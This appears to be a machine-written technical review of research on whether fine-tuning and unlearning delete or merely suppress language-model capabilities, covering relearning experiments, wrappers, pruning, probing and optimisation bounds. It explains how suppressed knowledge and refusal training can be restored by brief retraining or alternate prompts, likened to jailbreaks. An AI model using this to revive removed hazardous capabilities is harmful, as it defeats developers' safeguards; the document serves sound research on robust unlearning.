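# What fast relearning shows about capabilities suppressed by fine-tuning

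## Suppressing a capability and bringing it back: the basic experiment

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers use it to adapt a network to a new task or to remove a capability, such as answering questions about biological weapons or reciting a private address. A network fine-tuned to remove a capability fails ordinary tests of it. A short round of additional training, called relearning, often restores the capability much faster than the network first acquired it. Many researchers infer from this speed that fine-tuning left the original machinery in place and only stopped the network from using it.

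The inference may well be right in many cases, but relearning can be fast for other reasons. Some facts are quick to teach to any competent network, and others are easy to work out from related facts that nobody tried to remove. Telling these cases apart takes a controlled experiment.

### What training changes in a network

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it does this computation. Everything the model retains from training is stored in its weights, which stay fixed from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes for a particular input. The mechanism of a capability is the set of weights that produces it, together with the computation those weights carry out.

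Training adjusts the weights in many small moves called gradient steps. Each step starts from a batch of examples and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts them. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step goes the other way:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Pretraining is the long first phase, which starts from random weights and uses a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset, usually with a lower learning rate. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes rates ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average as common practice. A fine-tuned model therefore tends to stay close to its starting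 point. This is some reason to doubt that it has lost much capability, though a small change to the right weights could still break a mechanism.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices, to selected weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Deleting the correction restores the original matrix exactly, so when a developer suppresses a capability with a separate LoRA correction, the original mechanism is certainly still there, however the model behaves.

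### How fine-tuning suppresses a capability

Fine-tuning can suppress a capability without anyone intending it to. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained an eight-layer model on passages in English and in French, then continued training it on English alone. Nothing in the new data penalised French, yet the model almost stopped producing it well before the hundredth step.

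Developers train a model to refuse by demonstrating or rewarding refusals. The model learns to refuse similar requests, but its knowledge of the subject may not change. Brief further training can undo refusal training as well.

Unlearning aims at the knowledge itself. The developer assembles a forget set, the data whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, the data on which performance should hold up. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the usual training objective, so that each step makes the forget set less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights as a way to honour deletion requests without retraining from scratch. It remains one of the most widely adopted unlearning methods, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026). Jang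 and colleagues found that forgetting many samples at once badly degraded the rest of the model's performance, and a common variant, gradient difference, guards against such damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

The coefficient α sets how much the retain set counts; at zero, the method is plain gradient ascent.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on activations. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction u and a scale c, and keeps both fixed. Training then minimises

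L = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h_original(retain)‖²

where h is the activation at that layer. Forget-set text comes to produce activations that point in an arbitrary direction, which later layers cannot use, while other text produces roughly the activations it always did.

Each of these objectives measures outputs or activations and has no term for the weights that produce the capability. Gradient steps make whatever nearby change to the weights improves that measure, which could mean destroying the mechanism behind the capability or only blocking it.

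### The experiment in four stages

Jain and colleagues ran the full experiment on writing children's stories with a plot twist, a capability simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The researchers trained their original model on TinyStories-Instruct, a collection of short stories labeled for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. They then fine-tuned it not to write twists, using several versions of the training data, to produce the suppressed model. The most effective version reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, as measured by a classifier built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

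Jain and colleagues obtained the relearned model by training the suppressed model on twist stories again. They call this reverse fine-tuning, or reFT, because the data come from the original pretraining distribution. At the higher of their two fine-tuning learning rates, the share of stories with twists rose to 56% after 30 steps, 69% after 300 and 75% after 3,000.

The never-trained control was a model whose pretraining data had no twist stories and which was then trained to write them. It also began at 12%, which suggests that 12% is the floor of the measurement and that the suppressed model had lost the behaviour as far as the classifier could tell. The control reached 31% after 30 steps, 44% after 300 and 81% after 3,000. Earlier training on twists therefore gave the suppressed model a 25-point lead at the first two checkpoints, but the lead was gone by the last. These figures are rough.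 In another suppressed model the share went from 88% to 50% and back up to 75%, so we can be more confident that there was an early lead than that it was exactly 25 points.

Many studies only count the steps a model needs to relearn a suppressed capability, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that such a count is hard to interpret on its own. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) states the usual inference: "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed." In its test, a model edited to suppress a secret was trained on the secret itself, and one step raised the secret's probability above 90%. The unedited model, which had never lost the secret, needed two steps by the same count, so a difference of a step or two means little. The training may simply have taught the edited model the secret again, since fifty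 steps on background text that did not contain it left its probability below 0.3%. Better evidence that the secret survived comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of activations, which still scored perfectly on the edited model.

### Four explanations of the return

Fine-tuning may leave the capability's mechanism intact and add a suppressor, a change that blocks the mechanism's output or diverts the computation. Jain and colleagues call a small, localised change of this kind a wrapper, and they found wrappers in small models whose mechanisms they knew. Fine-tuning might also strengthen a competing capability until it determines the output on the relevant inputs. In either case, relearning only has to weaken or bypass whatever suppresses the mechanism.

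The mechanism may survive in damaged form, as a residual trace that relearning repairs. Damage of this sort comes in degrees, and Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built a dial for it. They took a suppressed model and mixed random noise N into its weights:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

When α is 0, the weights stay unchanged, and when α and β are both 1, nothing of them remains. Lee and colleagues then trained the damaged network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. They could gradually increase resistance to relearning, but this required more training to repair the damage.

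Ordinary fine-tuning can also move a model along this scale. In the bilingual experiment, Luo and colleagues recovered French immediately when they reintroduced it soon after the model stopped writing it. Relearning was much less effective once the model's activations no longer distinguished coherent French from shuffled French. An intact mechanism may therefore explain relearning early in fine-tuning, while a residual trace may explain it later. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), unlearned models whose forgotten knowledge was more accessible before relearning needed fewer steps to recover it (rank correlation −0.70). This result is equally consistent with a larger residual trace and with a weaker suppressor over an intact mechanism.

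A third possibility is that fine-tuning deleted the mechanism and relearning rebuilt the capability from related facts and skills that the model still has. A model that has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded may still know that it is a United Nations agency and that the United Nations dates from 1945. A little training on similar questions could be enough to get a good guess from it.

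Alternatively, fine-tuning may have deleted the mechanism, and the relearning data may have taught the capability from scratch. In that case, any model of the same general ability would learn it as quickly, and the fine-tuned model's earlier capability would not explain its speed.

Jang and colleagues counted a text as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than an average text it had never seen. A model can pass this test with the underlying mechanism intact, because it only measures outputs, so passing doesn't show that a capability was removed. Lee and colleagues pretrained a model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a model pretrained only on English until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

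Deeb and Roger propose a stricter standard. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. Unlearning has removed the answer if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero. If a model has unlearned the year the WHO was founded, for example, its weights would not be predictably different had that year been 1949 instead of 1948. A model fails this standard if it keeps an intact mechanism or a residual trace, and meets it if it has to learn the answer afresh. The capability may still come back in a model that meets the standard. If it comes back through adjacent knowledge, the developer has to decide whether to remove that knowledge too, which would make the model worse at legitimate uses. If the relearning data taught it directly, the person doing the relearning already had the information, and more thorough deletion would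 not have prevented the model from learning it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about how fast relearning goes, whether held-out facts return, and what happens to the weights. Held-out facts are suppressed facts that the experimenter leaves out of the relearning data and uses only for testing.

| Explanation | Speed of relearning | Held-out facts | Weights |
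|---|---|---|---|
| Intact mechanism and suppressor | Much faster than a never-trained control | Return with the retrained facts, if one suppressor covers them all | The mechanism's weights barely change; relearning undoes or bypasses the suppressor |
| Residual trace | Faster than the control, by a margin that shrinks with the damage | Some return | The mechanism's weights have changed but still resemble the original; relearning repairs them |
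| Deletion, then reconstruction | Level with a control that has the same adjacent knowledge; faster than a model without it | Only those that the model can infer | A new solution, with no need to resemble the old one |
| Deletion, then ordinary learning | Level with the control | Stay at chance | A new solution, shaped by the relearning data |

Speed is the easiest of the three to measure, but it depends most on the choice of comparison model. A network with random weights has to learn everything, including grammar, so relearning faster than it does is weak evidence that a model kept a particular capability. A better control has learned everything except the missing capability, so it has the same related knowledge as the suppressed model. A suppressed model that learns faster than this control has probably kept something specific to that capability. If the two learn equally fast, the suppressed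 model could be reconstructing the capability or learning it in the ordinary way.

Slow relearning is also ambiguous. In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues suppressed rules of an artificial grammar, then retrained the model on the full grammar. Recovery took longer the longer the suppression had run, and the delay began to grow while a probe could still read the suppressed rules almost perfectly from the activations. Continued fine-tuning had kept lowering the probability of those rules, and relearning first had to reverse that decrease. This result comes from a single training run.

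A sharper test holds out some of the facts. Deeb and Roger split a set of unlearned facts at random, retrain the model on one part and test it on the other. The facts must be impossible to infer from one another. Their example is the year the WHO was founded, since general knowledge narrows it to a period but does not distinguish 1948 from 1949. If the held-out facts return, the retraining data cannot have supplied them, so they must have been in the weights. Their failure to return is weaker evidence of deletion because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, fine-tuning might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts would then leave the others hidden. The test also suits facts better than skills, because it is hard to divide the ability to write code or a plot twist into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

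Comparing weights seems the most direct way to test whether a suppressed mechanism survived. If it did, the relearned model should still use it, and one might expect the loss to stay low all along the straight line between the original and relearned weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. The overall distance between weights is a poor substitute for such tests. Luo and colleagues found that suppression needed only a small displacement from the pretrained weights, but that the distance kept growing after the outputs had settled, roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as random fluctuations in the updates accumulated. A large distance from the original model may therefore reflect a long fine-tuning run more than a thorough suppression.

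## Reverse fine-tuning of small models whose mechanisms are known

It is easiest to judge whether a mechanism survived fine-tuning when we know what it looked like before. Nobody knows this for most capabilities of large language models, so Jain and colleagues worked mostly on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that count letters. They wrote one counter directly into a network's weights and trained another on strings from an artificial grammar. In these models, they could measure how quickly the old skill returned and inspect the mechanism behind it. They used the plot-twist models to check whether the results carry over to ordinary text.

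### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide an input x into two parts: x_i identifies the task, and x_d holds the material to work on. In "count the a's in this string", the instruction is x_i and the string is x_d. A capability C is a function f_C that assigns an answer to each x_d. A model M possesses the capability if, for every input x with that task's identifier, there is a layer l at which

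Readout_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

where Readout_l is a linear function of the activations at layer l. The definition is relative to a set of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, for example, but only numbers of up to eight bits.

Under this definition, a network can answer every question wrongly and still have the capability, as long as a linear readout could extract the right answer from an intermediate layer. This makes it possible to describe a suppressed capability precisely, but the bar is fairly low because later layers may not use that answer.

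Relevance describes how useful an old capability is for a new task. Suppose fine-tuning can turn f_C, the function that computes the old answer, into g ∘ f_C, which applies a further function g to that answer. The capability is strongly relevant if g ∘ f_C is correct across the whole distribution that the fine-tuning examples come from, and weakly relevant if it is correct on the examples but not on the wider distribution. If the task is to continue a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting words like "not" is only weakly relevant, because such words often appear in bad reviews but also occur in phrases like "not bad".

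Jain and colleagues call the function g a wrapper when the capability is weakly relevant, and in those cases they could often trace g to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network. They hypothesize that fine-tuning usually learns a small g and leaves f_C almost unchanged. They say a capability has revived when the model can do the old task again after they remove g or train the model to forget g.

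### Two counters and a misleading shortcut

Jain and colleagues built the hand-written counter with Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into transformer weights. The program marks every a in a string, counts the marks and outputs the total. The compiled network has three blocks, each with a single attention head, the component that determines which tokens a position draws information from. Its attention map shows that every position attends to the a's. Compiled weights are sparse and train unstably, so they added a little random noise to the weights. They then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 iterations to count b's.

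The learned counter is a transformer with about three million weights. Each training example consists of a task, a letter, a 250-token string from the grammar and the answer, such as the number of a's in the last 40 positions. Pretraining covered five kinds of task, including counting pairs such as aa and finding the sixth occurrence of a letter. Jain and colleagues varied how often the prompts named each letter. In the low-exposure version, 99.9% of prompts named a, 0.1% named b and none named c. In the high-exposure version, the shares were 50%, 30% and 20%. After 200,000 pretraining iterations, both versions counted a's almost perfectly, but the low-exposure model counted b's correctly only 27.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the high-exposure model.

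They then fine-tuned both versions to count only b's. In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's. A model that can count a's can answer correctly on these strings by adding one to that count, but this shortcut fails on all other strings.

The low-exposure model relied on the shortcut. When the correlation held in all the fine-tuning strings and the learning rate was 10⁻⁴, it reached 100% accuracy on test strings with the correlation and 1.6% on strings without it. Its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 15.2%. The compiled network behaved the same way because, as its attention maps show, it still attended to the a's after fine-tuning on correlated strings. With no correlation and a higher learning rate, it began to attend to the b's.

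### How much 3,000 iterations against 4,500 shows

Jain and colleagues retrained the suppressed models to count a's. For the compiled models, they used a lower learning rate than in fine-tuning, reasoning that recovery under such small steps is stronger evidence that the capability was never lost. They base the inference that a quickly recovered capability was never altered on theoretical results about speed of adaptation.

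The high-exposure grammar models counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 iterations, and the low-exposure models after about 3,000. The baseline, a network that had learned to count b's from scratch and was then trained to count a's, needed 4,500 iterations to reach perfect accuracy and did so only at the larger of the two learning rates.

This baseline could already read the grammar's strings and had a working counter, which it only had to redirect from one letter to another, so a lead over it is evidence about the letter a in particular. For the low-exposure models, though, the lead is a third of the baseline's time. An intact counter would explain a lead of that size, but a damaged one that training repairs would explain it equally well. So would related skills, because the suppressed model had also practised locating a's and counting pairs of them. The baseline lacked that practice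 if its pretraining covered only the counting of b's.

The gap in total training, measured as steps times learning rate, depends on which runs one compares, because the smaller rate is a tenth of the larger. If the low-exposure model needed 3,000 iterations at the smaller rate and the baseline used the larger, the low-exposure model's total was a fifteenth of the baseline's. If both used the same rate, it was two thirds. The baseline's failure to reach perfect accuracy at the smaller rate is therefore better evidence than the iteration counts.

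In the high-exposure models the lead is between four and forty-five times, which is hard to explain by noise. But these models had learned to count whichever letter the prompt named, and fine-tuning on b's kept most of that general counter in use, so fast relearning may mainly show that the shared part survived. Some of these models had also lost little of the skill. After 10,000 iterations of fine-tuning at the smallest learning rate, 10⁻⁶, high-exposure models still counted a's correctly at least 97.6% of the time. At 10⁻⁴, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%, and these more thoroughly suppressed models also regained the skill, even when Jain and colleagues used a small learning rate for relearning.

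The same concern applies to the low-exposure models that took the shortcut. A model that counts b's by counting a's and adding one still needs its counter for a's, so fine-tuning favored keeping the mechanism whose survival was in question. Consistent with this, low-exposure models relearned faster if their fine-tuning data had contained the correlation.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the old skill by training a model to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for a's. Relearning was about as fast as after ordinary fine-tuning, and faster than in either a network trained from scratch or the baseline that could already count b's. The grammar experiment of Luo and colleagues is independent evidence that a mechanism can persist after it stops being useful. Their fine-tuning strings never contained the deleted rules, so the model did not need to know them for the training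 task. Long after it stopped producing those rules, the model could still interpret them when they occurred earlier in a string, and it predicted the next token almost as well as possible.

### Evidence from pruning, probing and other prompts

Pruning, the deletion of parts of a network, leaves much less room than relearning for the possibility that the data taught the skill afresh. Jain and colleagues ran a suppressed model on the old task, computed the loss L and its gradient, and used the product of each weight w with its gradient to estimate the effect of deleting it:

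L(w set to 0) ≈ L − w · ∂L/∂w

Deletion should lower the loss on the old task the most where the product is large and positive. They set the highest-ranking weights to zero in one step, with no further training. In the grammar models, they deleted whole neurons, which they define as rows of a weight matrix.

In low-exposure models fine-tuned at a small rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and worsened the counting of b's. The procedure uses examples of the old task only to choose which neurons to delete. Deleting a large share of a network can amount to training it, but choosing a dozen neurons to delete is very unlikely to build a counter. The counter must already have been there, with the deleted neurons blocking its effect on the output. In the compiled network, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60%. The pruned network still gave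 a range of answers, so the gain did not come from repeating one common answer.

This is the paper's best evidence for wrappers, but it has limits. The single-weight result held only for networks fine-tuned on correlated strings. In the grammar models fine-tuned at the highest rate, pruning revealed a wrapper only when the correlation was perfect. High-exposure models sometimes learned what Jain and colleagues call an inhibitor, a wrapper that blocks the old capability instead of reusing it. In these cases, pruning only partly restored the capability, and only in models fine-tuned without the correlation.

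Jain and colleagues also trained a separate linear probe after each of the six blocks, leaving the network unchanged, to test whether the probe could read off the number of a's. In most fine-tuned models it could, and accuracy rose through the blocks much as in the original model. Accuracy dropped only in low-exposure models fine-tuned at the higher of the main experiment's two rates. Successful probing meets their definition of possessing a capability, but a probe can succeed on information that the network no longer uses. The correlation mattered here too, as probes read the number of a's better when more of the fine-tuning strings contained it.

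The two methods also detected damage that the speed of relearning did not show. At the highest fine-tuning rate, the probe results worsened, especially for low-exposure models. Models fine-tuned at that rate still revived the capability under relearning, for every share of correlated strings, so revival alone does not distinguish a damaged mechanism from an intact one.

Another experiment changed no weights after fine-tuning. During pretraining, three task symbols all meant "count". The researchers used the first with a, b and c, and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the first symbol. Afterwards the model could no longer count a's with that symbol, but it counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided that it had seen enough counting of b's in pretraining. In that case the old mechanism for counting a's still worked, and fine-tuning had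 only stopped the first symbol from triggering it. Using the other symbols is a small-scale version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do.

### The plot-twist models

The children's story models have 91 million weights, about thirty times as many as the grammar models. Jain and colleagues suppressed plot twists with three versions of the training data. All three left out the stories with a twist, and the first changed nothing else. The second also attached the instruction to write a twist to stories that had none, and the third replaced the instruction to use foreshadowing with the twist instruction. They ran each version at two learning rates, and the table gives the percentage of generated stories with a twist as relearning went on.

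| Model | Before relearning | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists left out, higher rate | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Twist instruction on stories without twists, higher rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twist instruction in place of foreshadowing, higher rate | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Twists left out, lower rate | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Twist instruction on stories without twists, lower rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
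| Twist instruction in place of foreshadowing, lower rate | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
| Never-trained control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Four of the six suppressed models wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before any relearning. Fine-tuning had only partly suppressed the behaviour in these models, so their rapid rise is weak evidence about deleted capabilities. Only the two models that started at 12% can be compared fairly with the control. One was fine-tuned at a higher rate than the other, but both led the control early in relearning and had lost that lead by 3,000 iterations.

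The lead is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. All but one of the figures in the table match a multiple of 1/16 after rounding, which suggests that each is based on sixteen stories. If so, 56% against 31% means nine stories against five, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The classifier that judged the stories adds some error too, since it was right on 92% of a held-out test set.

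The loss on stories with a twist is a steadier measure than one yes-or-no judgement per story, because it covers the model's prediction of every token. The suppressed models' loss fell within 30 to 300 iterations and settled at a level that the control never reached. So the suppressed models kept something from their earlier training on twist stories that the control did not learn from the relearning data. This could be the ability to construct a twist, or a broader familiarity with the kind of text in such stories.

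Probing gave similar evidence. Jain and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a story has a twist, using models pretrained with and without twist stories as upper and lower reference points. At the lower fine-tuning rate, none of the three versions removed a meaningful amount of this information. At the higher rate, the loss was larger but still small. The reference models make this result better controlled than the probes of the counting models. However, the classifiers test whether a model recognises twists, and a model might recognise a twist that it can no longer write.

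### When fine-tuning did alter the mechanism

The fine-tuning learning rate largely determined whether a mechanism survived. When a compiled counter was fine-tuned at a rate of 10⁻², relearning restored its old attention pattern, even with steps a hundred times smaller than those used in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at 10⁻¹, the same procedure did not restore the pattern, which Jain and colleagues attribute to damage from the large rate.

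In another compiled network, damage appeared at a much lower learning rate. This network finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the one in fifth place. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to pick out the letter at a different place, which should require changing only the reading step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the sorting step survived and accuracy on the new task reached 91.1%. At 10⁻³, fine-tuning distorted the sorting step and accuracy was only 28.5%. At 10⁻¹, accuracy was 99.3% although the sorting was distorted, so the network must have found another way to solve the task. These figures come from fine-tuning without the misleading correlation.

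Compiled networks may be unusually fragile, because a hand-written program has none of the redundancy that networks tend to acquire in ordinary training. Still, they show that fine-tuning can destroy a relevant mechanism even when it is ready for use.

Luo and colleagues offer an explanation of why the learning rate matters so much. In their grammar experiment, the time fine-tuning took to suppress a behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate η, while the time it took to erode the underlying representations was inversely proportional to η². They attribute the suppression to a consistent push from the training data, and the erosion to accumulated noise in the updates. Raising the rate tenfold should therefore bring suppression ten times sooner and erosion a hundred times sooner, which makes a fixed run of 10,000 iterations far more likely to reach the stage at which the mechanism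 itself decays. They measured these relationships with Adam, a standard training algorithm. Jain and colleagues used a close variant of Adam for the grammar models but a different algorithm for the compiled ones, so the relationships may not hold for the compiled models.

### Later replications and challenges

The wrapper hypothesis spread quickly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, cites Jain and colleagues as evidence that current fine-tuning methods mainly make shallow edits. It attributes the ease of undoing refusal training to this.

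A later study, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), repeated parts of the experiment on a mechanism that ordinary pretraining had produced. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Fine-tuning on the task amplified the existing mechanism, and fine-tuning on corrupted data changed it only locally, much as the wrapper hypothesis predicts. Retraining on the original data produced what the researchers call neuroplasticity, after the brain's capacity to reorganise itself. The term fits a mechanism that forms again at least as well as an old one that is unmasked.

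Studies of circuits, the connected components that carry out a particular task, have found changes from fine-tuning that are harder to describe as a small addition to the original model. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) scored each connection by its influence on the model's predictions and compared the top 5% before and after fine-tuning. The connections that appeared and disappeared were concentrated in the middle layers, while the early layers barely changed. The old circuit may still exist, since a connection can drop out of the top 5% and remain usable. But the changes in the middle layers are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning generally works by adjusting the last stages of an otherwise unchanged computation.

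Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured damage to existing circuits more directly in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, to scientific question-answering, and compared ordinary fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the new task faster, but the attention heads in its original circuits were disrupted more and it lost more of its earlier abilities. The result suggests that Jain and colleagues' conclusion depends on the training method as well as the learning rate.

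*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning left the overall geometry of a model's activations largely undisturbed but substantially changed which features were active. It identified these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, each active on few inputs. The autoencoders were trained before fine-tuning and then kept fixed. Because activations can look alike overall while much of their content differs, a probe that still reads one quantity accurately, such as a letter count, shows that this quantity is available but is little evidence about the rest of the computation.

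Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later counterpart to the pruning experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new biographies only. When the new answers overlapped with B's answers but not A's, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later declined slowly. No fact from A reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from knowledge the network still held.

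Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that moved the activations for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the answers common in the new data. Subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. Like pruning, these interventions undo part of what fine-tuning did without teaching the model the lost facts. They support the view that a simple change can hide intact knowledge, although here the change affects the activations for every old fact and is not confined to a few neurons.

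The slow decline came instead from changes specific to each fact, which built up over fine-tuning and gradually erased the facts themselves, so undoing the common shift helped less and less. When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start, with no collapse or recovery. The model and training procedure were the same in both cases, so whether fine-tuning mostly hid the old facts or mostly erased them depended on the new data.

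## What the number of steps and samples measures

Researchers measure the speed of relearning in gradient steps, training examples, or both. If a capability returns after a few steps, the weights probably did not have to change much. If it returns after a few examples, those examples probably contained too little information to have taught it. The first inference relies on results about optimisation and the second on information theory, so either can fail while the other holds.

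### The theory behind the inference

Jain and colleagues support their inference from fast relearning by citing theoretical results from two papers on causal models. In the earlier one, *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Bengio, Deleu and colleagues studied pairs of variables in which one causes the other, as altitude affects temperature. A model can describe such a pair in the causal direction, with a distribution of altitudes and a rule that gives the temperature at each altitude. A model in the reverse direction, from temperature to altitude, can fit the same data perfectly. If new data then come from a more mountainous country, the causal model only has to update its distribution of altitudes, while the reverse model has to update both its distribution of temperatures and its rule for getting altitude from temperature. Bengio and colleagues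 conjectured that the causal model adapts faster, and they used speed of adaptation to identify the cause.

The later paper tested the conjecture. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, started from a standard bound for stochastic gradient descent, the form of training in which each step uses the gradient on a small random sample. Let d be the squared distance from the starting weights to the nearest weights that solve the task, B the largest size the gradient can reach, and c/√T the learning rate for a run of T steps. The average of the weights over the run then satisfies

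expected error ≤ (d/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where the error is the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value. The term d/c is the cost of starting far from a solution, and cB² is the cost of the noise in individual gradients. A larger c reduces the cost of distance and raises the cost of noise. The sum is smallest at c = √d/B, where both terms equal B√d and the bound becomes B√d/√T. Setting this equal to a target error e and solving for T gives

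T = B²d/e²

For the models that Le Priol and colleagues analysed, B is 2, so with a target error of 0.1 the formula becomes T = 400d. A model at distance 1 from the nearest solution needs 400 steps, and a model at distance 0.1, where d is 0.01, needs 4. The best learning rate is e/B², or 0.025, in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the distance.

It is reasonable to treat fast relearning as evidence that a capability was suppressed. If fine-tuning suppressed it with a small change to the weights, a nearby set of weights restores it, and relearning should reach them quickly. A model that never had the capability probably starts further from any weights that provide it and should take longer.

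### What the bound leaves open

The bound implies that a model starting close to a good solution learns quickly, but an experimenter observes the speed and wants to infer the closeness. Part of that inference is sound. If the gradient norm never exceeds B, each step at learning rate γ moves the weights by at most γB, so after T steps the model is within TγB of where it started. A model that recovers in 4 steps at a learning rate of 0.025, with B equal to 2, has therefore found a good solution no more than 0.2 from its starting point. This holds whether or not the loss is convex.

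The number of steps and samples doesn't show which solution the model found. In the bound, d is the distance to the nearest solution, which need not be the original weights. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs (a + b)·x and the right answer is x, so every pair with a + b = 1 is a solution. The original model has a = 1 and b = 0, so a is the mechanism. Fine-tuning suppresses the output in one copy by setting b to −1, and deletes the mechanism in another copy by setting a to 0. Both copies now output zero, and both are the same distance from the nearest solution, about 0.71. The gradient depends only on a + b, so they relearn at the same speed. The suppressed copy ends at a = 1.5, b = −0.5, because training strengthens the mechanism and removes half of the suppressor instead of restoring the original weights.

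In a real network a mechanism involves many weights, and deleting it would usually move the model further from a solution than blocking its output would. This is a plausible claim about networks, but it does not follow from the bound.

The bound also assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl. Large networks do not satisfy this, but the assumption may be closer to true in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) cites Malladi and colleagues (2023), who found that prompt-based fine-tuning of language models often behaves as if the model's outputs were linear in its weights. In that regime, the usual loss is convex. Improvement on a test question then accumulates according to the remaining errors and the overlap between its gradient and those of the training examples. The overlap could be large because one suppressor covers both the test question and the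 training examples, or because both draw on the same related skills, and the speed of improvement would look the same in either case.

Finally, an upper bound limits how slow training can be. A model may do much better than its bound, so one that starts further from a solution can overtake one that starts closer. In simulations with 100 random pairs of old and new distributions, Le Priol and colleagues found that models that started closer did tend to have a smaller error after 100 steps. Their models were small tables of probabilities with a convex loss, the setting where the bound ought to work best.

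### Cases in which the wrong model adapts faster

Le Priol and colleagues found that even in this setting the model that learns faster can have the wrong structure. The conjecture held by a wide margin when the new data differed in the distribution of the cause. For variables that take K values each, the squared distance to a solution is at least K times larger for the reverse model. K was 20 in their simulations, so the upper bound on the number of steps is at least twenty times higher for the reverse model.

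The result changed when the intervention was on the effect, making it independent of the cause. The causal model then starts closer only if the new distribution of the effect lies within a certain radius of a point determined by the original distributions. When Le Priol and colleagues drew the original distributions uniformly at random, this radius was small, and the reverse model started closer and learned faster. The causal model was still ahead on average over an equal mix of the two interventions. With sparser distributions, the causal model had only a slight lead after a change to the cause, and neither model led after a change to the effect.

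Both models made identical predictions before the data changed, so they began with identical errors. This resembles comparing a suppressed model with a never-trained control that behaves the same way, and the model with the wrong causal structure sometimes learned faster. The result does not refute the inference from fast relearning, because causal direction differs from the survival of a capability. But it is awkward that a paper cited as formal support for the inference contains counterexamples to the conjecture that inspired the paper.

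The distance also depends on how the weights encode the model. Le Priol and colleagues repeated the analysis for normally distributed variables, using two parameterizations of the same distributions. After a change to the cause, the causal model is provably no further from a solution than the reverse model under one parameterization, and it was usually closer under the other.

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, studied systems of 10 to 20 variables, with a small neural network to predict each one. Networks that used only the variables linked to their target adapted considerably faster than networks that used all the other variables. Among the networks limited to linked variables, those whose links ran in the causal direction were only slightly faster than the rest. Networks that used all the other variables also adapted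 faster to the changed part of the system if they had been pretrained with meta-learning, which optimises directly for quick adaptation. A developer can therefore train a model to adapt quickly without giving it the right structure, and can also use methods that slow fine-tuning without removing any capability.

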